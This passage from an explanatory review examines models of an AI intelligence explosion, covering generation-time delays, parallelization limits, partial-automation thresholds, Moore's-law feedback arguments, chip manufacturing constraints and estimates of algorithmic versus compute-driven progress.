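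If the generation time is fixed, capability cannot reach a vertical asymptote, however much AI improves in each generation. Only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and each one adds a finite amount. Suppose that each new system improves on the last by the square of the last system's capability. In the continuous equation this is n = 2, which has an asymptote. With a fixed delay, capability instead grows "doubly exponentially", which is faster than any exponential, but it remains finite on every date.

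An asymptote requires infinitely many trips around the loop in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Trips of 1 year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on all fit into two years. But if the trips take 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, even though each trip is shorter than the last. Ord proves that an asymptote requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that capability rises without any ceiling. Adding the same small amount of capability on each trip is enough if the trips shorten fast enough, but a loop with a fixed delay never has an asymptote, even if every trip multiplies capability a millionfold.

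Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. In the continuous equation, which has no delay, this happens only in a narrow range of cases, such as dA/dt = A × log A, but it is the normal result once a delay is included. For example, if AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would have a finite value on every date, although many people would conclude from the first three months that it was heading for an asymptote.

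The generation time stays above zero because training runs take time, factories need time to introduce new chips, and experiments contain long chains of calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own instructions and tools, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

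Developers may be able to shorten some of the longer delays. Forethought's earlier report on software-driven explosions identifies training time and expensive experiments as bottlenecks but describes possible ways around both. For example, more efficient algorithms could shorten each training run. Ord accepts that AI might cut any of these times by a large factor, but doubts that it could cut them without limit.

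In the example with n = 1.5, suppose that efficiency can't double faster than once every three months, because each doubling needs a new training run. The first five doublings are unaffected and end just before month 34. After that, efficiency doubles every three months. This limit removes the asymptote, but efficiency still reaches about 170 times its starting level by month 41, when the original curve reaches infinity. It is then growing sixteenfold a year, compared with twofold at the start.

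Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar course. Progress would start as an exponential at the speed of human research. Its growth rate would rise as AI took over more of the work and shortened the loop, then settle into a faster exponential at machine speed. Progress would eventually level off as AI approached some limit. Much of the danger could come in the third phase, when progress is fastest, even though the growth rate is no longer rising. Because so much depends on the generation time, Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report it, especially for pretraining and for the post-training in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

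*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. Its reproduction number compares how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. The threshold for runaway improvement is 1, as in Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear chain reaction. More compute or more researchers can make gains compound sooner, but they can't make an improvement grow by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however large the research effort. To go faster, developers must shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

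### Whether a million researchers can work at once

Jones's equation also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. At λ = 0.6, this implies that 100,000 times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times faster. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. It couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many of today's engineers joined the team, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

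Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort a project can use at once. The limit depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at the same time and software for running teams of AI agents. Researchers above the limit add nothing until the technology improves.

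If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the limit makes no difference and the usual condition applies. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once but doesn't cause lasting acceleration.

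This weakens the historical evidence for an explosion, but not the evidence against one. If AI efficiency has grown more slowly than research inputs, Trammell's model rules out an explosion from software alone, as the standard model does. If it has grown faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but Trammell's gives no answer without a measurement of how quickly parallelization technology improves. He says hardly anyone has studied this. One experiment he suggests is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, and see at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

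Copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records with less training than people need, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines take over research. But identical copies also have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### How much automation an explosion needs

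The discussion so far has assumed that AI does all the research. Economists have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about partial automation. According to Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?*, which describes work by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, growth runs away only if AI automates invention completely. If people still have to do part of the work and that part is important enough, growth stays steady. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that partial automation can be enough. Their shorter account for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, puts the threshold at 13% of tasks, if AI automates the same share in every sector of the economy.

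Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how AI and human labour combine. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use the standard Cobb–Douglas formula. If AI does a share f of the tasks in a field of research, doubling AI labour multiplies total research effort by 2^f, however much AI labour there already is. When AI does 20% of the tasks, for example, each doubling adds about 15% to research effort. In Clancy's account, the tasks left to people can limit total research effort, so extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing.

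Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, partial automation changes the exponent to n = 1 + fλ − β. The exponent is above 1 when f × r is above 1, so AI must automate a share f greater than 1/r.

The research model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues applies this idea to several sectors at once. Better software lets the same chips run more AI workers. Better hardware lets the same budget buy more compute. Both increase the supply of AI labour for research in every sector, which is what they call a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. For software and hardware research, the strengths simply add up:

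(software share × software r) + (hardware share × hardware r) + contribution of the rest of the economy > 1

The model uses historical estimates to set r at about 1 for software and about 5 for hardware. The 13% threshold implies that the rest of the economy would add about 1.5 if AI automated all of it. The other thresholds follow from these values.

| Where AI automates tasks | Strength of the loops at full automation | Share needed for an explosion |
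|---|---|---|
| Every sector equally | 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100%, and then only at the edge |

Hardware research matters so much because its returns have diminished slowly. If AI does 20% of it, doubling AI labour raises hardware research effort by 15%. With r = 5, that increase is enough to double computing power per dollar, which doubles AI labour again. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating a task in the production of final goods.

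The estimated r for software research is 1, on the boundary between explosive and fading growth. If AI does all of the research, a doubling of AI labour leads to exactly one further doubling, which is steady exponential growth. Growth from software alone would be explosive if the true r were 1.2 and would fade if it were 0.8. The estimate could easily be wrong by that much, so the model can't show whether a software-only explosion is possible.

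Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but that doesn't mean the world has passed the 13% threshold. Coding is only part of AI research, and the threshold applies to every sector, including chip research and the production of ordinary goods. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks, which is below the threshold, would double the long-run growth rate of output. Further automation raises growth much more steeply near the threshold, because each round of growth produces another that is nearly as large.

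### The six-year simulation

In their best-known result, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. Software alone contributes 1 to the condition, which is exactly the threshold, so even a small amount of automation elsewhere pushes the total above it. Hardware contributes 5% of 5, or 0.25, and the rest of the economy contributes a little under 0.1, for a total of about 1.3.

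The predicted date is therefore less convincing than the direction. Like the other continuous models, this one assumes that each improvement feeds back immediately, but the real hardware loop is slow. Only a few cycles would fit into six years, so Ord's argument about generation time applies strongly here. The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. The paper presents the simulation as an illustration and warns that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to approach a singularity.

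Davidson, Halperin and colleagues do deal with bottlenecks elsewhere in the paper. If human tasks hold up the rest, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and the growth that AI causes trails off. But they show that growth can still be explosive if AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks fast enough. The outcome then depends on whether AI takes over new tasks faster than the remaining human tasks become the limit, rather than on a fixed threshold of 13%, and the model can't predict which will happen faster. This largely removes the conflict with Clancy's account, in which the share of work that AI can't do never shrinks to zero.

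### Measuring the strength of the loop

Instead of counting automated tasks, a modeller can ask how much more research gets done when AI improves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build their condition from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three of them:

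1. how much AI efficiency rises when research effort rises, which is r;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its efficiency rises.

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates even with no additional people or chips.

To put numbers into the test, they measure capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They set the first elasticity at 1. For the third, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress therefore accelerates if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have met the condition if switching to it had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

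The only evidence on the second elasticity is rough. In February 2025, AI had no clear positive effect on engineers' productivity. By Opus 4.8, Claude had gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers had reported working about four times as fast with it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs compute. Both points suggest the loop was even weaker than the 9% figure implies.

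But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the effect would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. The calculation is therefore fairly good evidence that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the latest models.

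Even a measurement above the threshold wouldn't show that acceleration would last. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. Total compute use falls by just under half, and further improvements to the same process save almost nothing. Progress would speed up and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Some processes are also close to their limits. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

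Acceleration could also be confined to certain skills, since the loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration, in tasks such as coding and mathematics where a computer can check the answer, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. This is a version of Chalmers's worry that one capacity might explode while the ones people care about hardly rise. Some measures could even go to infinity without much consequence. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100% reliability on the tasks in question, even if it gets no better at other tasks.

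It is also hard to decide whose loop to measure, because developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and use one another's tools. Burtsev shows that a group of developers can be above the threshold together while each of them is below it alone. Suppose that a gain of one unit at either of two companies leads to a further 0.7 units at that company and 0.4 at the other. Measured separately, each company is below the threshold of 1. But if both gain one unit, each then gains another 1.1, 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, and the gains keep growing. Both companies could truthfully report that their own research was not self-amplifying, and a regulator who checked them one at a time would miss the acceleration.

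## The doubling of computer hardware as a driver

Most of the models above hold the chips fixed and let AI find better software, but the oldest quantitative argument for an intelligence explosion holds the ability of AI researchers fixed and lets their chips improve at the rate of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The 33 million-fold rise between 1972 and 2022 that Thorstad cites equals 25 doublings in 50 years.

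### Four versions of the argument

Yudkowsky gave the simplest version in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Suppose AI researchers as capable as human ones take over and run on the chips they improve. Their first doubling takes 24 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months, then 6, then 3. The series 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 48 months, so computing speed reaches infinity four years after AI reaches human level.

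In a mailing-list post that November, Yudkowsky used the series to answer Hanson, who had suggested that each gain in intelligence might be harder to achieve than the last. Yudkowsky argued that no gain in intelligence was necessary, because researchers whose speed kept doubling could complete any task, however steeply its difficulty rose. The argument would then not need Chalmers's proportionality thesis. But designing faster chips is itself a task that might get harder. If each doubling took twice as much thinking as the one before, every doubling would take 24 months and progress would not accelerate.

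Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI research began, had published a more careful model eleven years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, kept the human researchers at work and supposed that somebody buys artificial ones to join them:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and starts at 1; x is the amount of computing a dollar buys; and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that x doubles every four years while the community stays at its original size. When there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, c is 2 and x doubles every two years.

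If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The community's capacity then becomes infinite in under five years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget by 99% delays the explosion by about 17 years but doesn't prevent it, because chips keep getting cheaper. Solomonoff guessed that the hardware for 10,000 human-level machines would cost $100 million by 2025, and that spending $10 million a year from then on would make capacity infinite about 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected capacity to grow at least a hundredfold.

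In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec modelled what happens when computers replace people as the source of knowledge. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that V = e^W, where V is speed and W is knowledge. If a constant number of people add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers add to W at a rate proportional to their speed, then V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises towards zero. Speed doubles between 48 and 24 months before t reaches zero, and doubles again by 12 months before, as in Yudkowsky's series.

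Moravec called the assumption that computing speed grows exponentially with knowledge (V = e^W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Under weaker assumptions, his model still produced a singularity if speed rose as e^√W, but not if speed was proportional to knowledge. It also produced one if total computing power rose with the square of knowledge, which could happen if computers became both faster and more numerous.

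In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 machines built over the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he explained the acceleration by two processes. Knowledge improves computers, which produce more knowledge, and the resources that society spends on computing grow exponentially. The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but nothing becomes infinite at a fixed date.

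Kurzweil ruled out infinite knowledge partly because he found it hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, saw no clear reason why the resources in Kurzweil's equations should grow on a fixed schedule. If greater knowledge also made society richer, and so able to buy more computers, the equations would have a singularity too. Sandberg found that any model in which growth feeds back more than proportionally tends to produce one. Such equations are easy to write, so the evidence has to come from data on chips.

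### How much research each doubling needs

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, objected that over the previous half century doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of people doing hardware research. He doubted that anyone would expect chips to improve twice as fast if the number of hardware researchers doubled the following year, and he asked whether anybody had figures on this.

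Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback. He found it implausible as an actual scenario because he saw no reason to assume endless doublings or AI researchers with exactly human abilities. He thought the real explosion would come from greater intelligence and would be faster. He claimed that, with a Manhattan Project behind him and a computer as powerful as a brain, he could build an AI of more than human ability within five years. The original essay had predicted a singularity by 2021. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked it "obsolete" and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

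The figures Hanson wanted were published 22 years later in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which compared the density of transistors on chips with the research effort of the companies that developed them. The paper measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, density kept doubling about every two years, but the effort behind it rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad cites this fall in research productivity as evidence against an explosion.

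The eighteen-fold rise in research effort is only about four doublings, however, while density doubled about 22 times over the same period. Each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density, so each doubling of density took about 15% more research effort than the one before. In the notation of Jones's equation, β is about 0.2 (2^0.2 is 1.15), and r is about 5 if λ is 1. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors estimated a β of about 3. Returns to chip research have diminished unusually slowly, which is why hardware research has such a large effect in the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

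Both sides can use the same data because one assumes human researchers and the other assumes AI researchers. Companies had to double their research effort about every ten years to keep Moore's law going, and they can't keep hiring more people forever. If AI running on the chips did the research, each doubling of computing power would double the workforce, while the next doubling would require only 15% more research effort.

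Adding this difficulty to Yudkowsky's series changes it little. The doublings take 24, 13.8, 7.9, 4.5 months and so on, and the total rises from 48 months to 56. On its own, the eighteen-fold fall in productivity isn't a strong objection to the hardware argument.

The measure of research effort is a weakness because chip companies' research budgets pay for test wafers and laboratory equipment as well as thinking, while AI researchers running on faster chips supply only the thinking. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer than five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of thinking alone, and fewer still as chips approach physical limits. They still think the number is likely to be above one, and give the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration without software improvements.

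### The time it takes to make a chip

In Yudkowsky's series, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes. No factory could change its equipment that quickly, let alone make the chips and install them in the computers that run the researchers. Suppose instead that thinking takes 12 of the original 24 months, physical work takes the other 12, and only the thinking speeds up. The table gives the length of each doubling in months.

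| Doubling | Yudkowsky's series | With 15% more research each time | With half of the time physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 13.8 | 18 |
| Third | 6 | 7.9 | 15 |
| Fourth | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| All doublings together | 48 | 56 | no limit |

In the last column, progress settles into one doubling a year. That is twice the old speed but still steady exponential growth, as expected from Ord's result about fixed delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If the delay from physical work were only a tenth of the original 24 months, the doublings would settle at 2.4 months each, and computing power would grow 32-fold a year.

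AI already does some of the work of designing chips. In 2021 Google researchers described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that places the large blocks of circuitry on a chip. It learns by trial and error, and it produced layouts in under six hours that would have taken engineers months. Google has used it for several generations of its own AI chips. It placed 25 blocks on the 2024 generation, Trillium, with wiring about 6% shorter than in the engineers' layouts. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that older placement software often did as well or better. Google replied that the group had left out the pre-training on earlier chips that the method needs.

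Later systems work on other parts of the design. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found unnecessary bits in a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google planned to use the simpler circuit in an upcoming chip. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had led the AlphaChip work, founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate the whole design process and raised $300 million for it in January 2026. These systems can shorten the design stage and make each chip somewhat better, but they don't speed up manufacturing.

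Factories can begin printing a new chip within weeks of its design being ready, according to Davidson and colleagues. But they estimate that it takes roughly a year to print as many chips as already exist, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled about every 12 months. A developer could get enough new chips for its largest training runs sooner by giving those runs a bigger share of the supply.

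The chips then have to reach a data centre and start working. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers delays of one and two quarters between sale and operation. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to developers, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. So some of the physical delay can shrink, and AI might help. But even if AI designed a new chip in an afternoon, replacing most of the world's stock with it would take about a year at current production rates. The hardware loop now looks much more like the last column of the table than like Yudkowsky's series.

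### Better chips and more spending

People have predicted the end of the trend for almost as long as they have extrapolated it. In the same mailing-list thread as Yudkowsky's post, Leitl (1996) wrote that computing was already in "the saturation zone", with memory bandwidth hardly rising and the limits of chip printing ahead. Transistor counts kept doubling for another quarter century. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, but he also expected a new technology to replace them, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

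No such replacement for silicon has arrived, although designers have gained a lot by building chips specially for AI. Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, cost about $1,600 and performed 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second in standard arithmetic, about 200 times fewer per dollar than he predicted. The card is several times faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI models can use, but this doesn't close the gap.

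For anyone who expects hardware to drive an intelligence explosion, the immediate problem is probably the pace of improvement rather than physical limits. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about a millionfold more, or 20 doublings, which would take more than fifty years at the present pace. Most of the recent growth in AI compute has come from buying more chips. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, except for transistor density, which comes from Bloom and colleagues.

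| Measure | Growth per year | Months to double |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 1971–2014 | 1.4 times | 24 |
| Computing power per dollar, AI chips | 1.3 times | 32 |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times | 16 |
| World stock of AI compute, in 2025 | 3 times | 8 |
| Compute used to train a leading model | 4–5 times | 5–6 |

Each year, better chips provide 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, and companies spend 1.7 times as much. Together, these yield about 2.2 times as much new compute each year, and about two-thirds of that growth, counted in doublings, comes from spending. The new compute installed in 2025 was 2.7 times the 2024 amount, so the two long-run averages don't explain all of that increase. Computing power per dollar, the measure closest to what Solomonoff and Kurzweil had in mind, is the slowest trend in the table. Kurzweil thought its doubling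 time had fallen to a year by 2001. For AI chips it is now more than two and a half years, which is hard to reconcile with a growth rate that itself keeps growing.

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit. Allowing for installation delays, Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of these were running. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million, up from 400,000 a year earlier. Over that year, its data centres' electrical capacity roughly tripled while its computing power rose about fourfold, so most of its growth came from having more chips.

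The leading developers have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the chip industry.

Spending can't keep rising at this rate for long without a much larger economy. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and takes most of the operating profits of the companies building the most. Five more years of 70% annual growth would bring it to about $14 trillion, more than a tenth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that frontier developers can keep quadrupling their compute only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. But it doesn't expect progress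 to stop abruptly otherwise, since even flat spending would add chips for years and the chips would still improve.

The record so far suggests that people still control the growth of hardware, although Kurzweil wrote that progress would "get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion of having a hand on the plug. The fastest-growing input is money, and company boards and their lenders decide each year how much to spend. Any one company may feel unable to stop while its rivals continue, but that pressure comes from competition, not Moore's law.

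### Whether faster chips mean more capable AI

Hanson's first objection to the series, in a message that Lorrey (1996) quoted, was that "Computer power does not equal smartness." Moravec, who had more confidence in hardware, predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would have the hardware needed to match the brain's general intellectual performance in the 2020s. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

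Computing power alone doesn't determine research ability, as today's data centres show. Kurzweil estimated that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second if the simulation needs to reproduce only what each region does, and 10¹⁹ if it needs to reproduce the detailed behaviour of every neuron. On the lower estimate, about ten H100s match one brain, and OpenAI had enough chips at the end of 2025 to match 170,000, but it did not have 170,000 artificial researchers who could each do everything a human colleague could. On the higher estimate, the same chips would match only 170 brains. Forecasters can't use the hardware trend to predict when human-level AI researchers will arrive, because reasonable estimates of the computing power they need differ a thousandfold.

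Even after such researchers exist, a doubling of computing power would more readily double their number than their speed, which is not quite what Yudkowsky imagined. Chip designers now gain performance mainly by doing more calculations at once, while the time for each step in a chain of calculations has fallen much more slowly. If twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast, successive doublings take 24, 16, 10.7, 7.1 months and so on, for a total of 72 months. The total is still finite, but this assumes that the work can be divided among ever more researchers, which Trammell doubts, and that factories keep up.

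More compute may also bring smaller and smaller gains in ability, as Thorstad argues. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, shows chess ratings rising almost linearly for more than thirty years while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. The problem of scale described earlier applies here too. But if research ability behaves similarly, each doubling of hardware would add the same amount to it. With factories limiting the world to one doubling a year, hardware would then give AI researchers the same modest improvement every year.

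AI developers mostly use additional chips in ways that don't appear in Yudkowsky's series, such as training larger models and running more experiments. These uses can raise capability before AIs match human researchers, and they don't require better chips as long as somebody pays for more of them.

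## How much of AI progress comes from computing power

While developers bought more compute, they also found better training methods and better data. A feedback loop that improves only software would lack the gains from added compute, so it has less potential if compute, rather than better methods, produced most of the past progress.

### How researchers split the credit

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same score a year later. If this year's model matches last year's with a sixth of the training compute, algorithmic progress was sixfold. This measure counts everything except the amount of compute as "algorithmic", including better training data.

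Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a calculation that is easy to follow. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here log is the natural logarithm, k is how much capability increases with additional compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family use the same methods but different amounts of compute, so differences in their scores should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points.

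Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 points a year. A developer could take that gain as a higher score for the same compute, or as the same score for less compute. The saving in compute is:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, so a little over half of the gain came from better methods and the rest from more compute.

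The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 gives a fourfold fall each year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives a twentyfold fall. A lower k means that compute contributes less to the rise, so better methods must account for more of it. When statistical error is also included, the estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year.

### The main estimates

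Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a similar equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, judged by how well each predicted the next word of standard texts. The compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That compounds to about a 22,000-fold reduction between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounts for nearly 60% of the combined growth, counted in doublings. A second method, which averages how much each factor improves the predicted scores, attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute.

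The 22,000-fold saving comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years. No pair of models in the data showed a saving of that size, and the paper warns that some methods might work only at certain scales.

Later estimates vary enormously, partly because they answer different questions. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the least training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. This shows how fast other developers can reproduce an existing capability, not how fast the best models improve. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looks at both. Progress in the top models came mostly from training compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, far more than the gains from better methods, whether shared or secret. Better methods mattered much more in reducing the size of the model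 needed to reach a given score.

These figures all concern training, but the growth models described earlier depend on how much research labour AI can supply from a fixed stock of chips, and therefore on the cost of running a model. Evidence on that cost is more limited. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

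Narrowing these ranges would make it much clearer whether an explosion is likely. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran a model of automated research thousands of times with different plausible inputs, and 49% of the runs produced a software explosion. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined.

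### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform as well without it. Most of the innovations saved less than half of the compute. All of them together, including the change of basic design, made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as one built with pre-2017 methods. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the innovations overlap.

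The researchers then compared two designs at different model sizes: the older LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, and the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the two curves puts the gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

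Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, also matters more at large scale, and by 2023 it had contributed another 3.7-fold gain. Everything else counted contributed only 2.6-fold. Multiplied together with the gain from the other scale-dependent innovation, these come to about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total.

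Measured algorithmic progress can depend on how much compute a developer uses and which older design its methods are compared with. Suppose a developer adopted the transformer in 2017, invented nothing afterwards, and bought more chips every year. Its methods would seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but they would show no improvement over its own 2017 design. For one type of transformer, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a growth rate of 63% a year or zero, depending only on which older design they compare it with. They estimate that at very small scales, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give.

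The experiments were small, however. The largest models had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the LSTM curve is extrapolated to roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM trained. There were also no experiments on training data. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly secure, since earlier work on speech had found the same, but the figure of 352 could easily be wrong by a lot.

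### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

Anson Ho, a lead author on both the 2024 and 2025 estimates, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The error bars in the published estimates for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate includes post-training, which the published estimates mostly miss because developers reveal so little about it.

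Ho now thinks that earlier models of the software intelligence explosion assumed too little software progress, at about threefold a year. Raising that figure to tenfold would increase the number of doublings a year from about 1.6 to about 3.3. If the estimates of research effort stay the same, this would roughly double r, the returns to research, and move many estimates of r from around 1 to well above 1.

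Second, those models attribute to researchers gains that came from buying compute. If a two-thousandfold increase in compute made an old invention look better every year, new research didn't produce that improvement, and it would stop in a software explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed. As a hypothetical example, if a tenfold yearly gain consists of a twofold gain from new ideas and a fivefold gain from using old ideas at larger scale, then researchers produced one doubling, not 3.3, and r ends up about a third lower than before either correction. With a different split, r could end up higher.

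Nobody has measured that division, so the net effect is unknown. Ho came away thinking an explosion was less likely, but he doesn't think the need for compute rules it out. Automated researchers might find methods that work much better with the same compute, or ideas that look old but scale unusually well.

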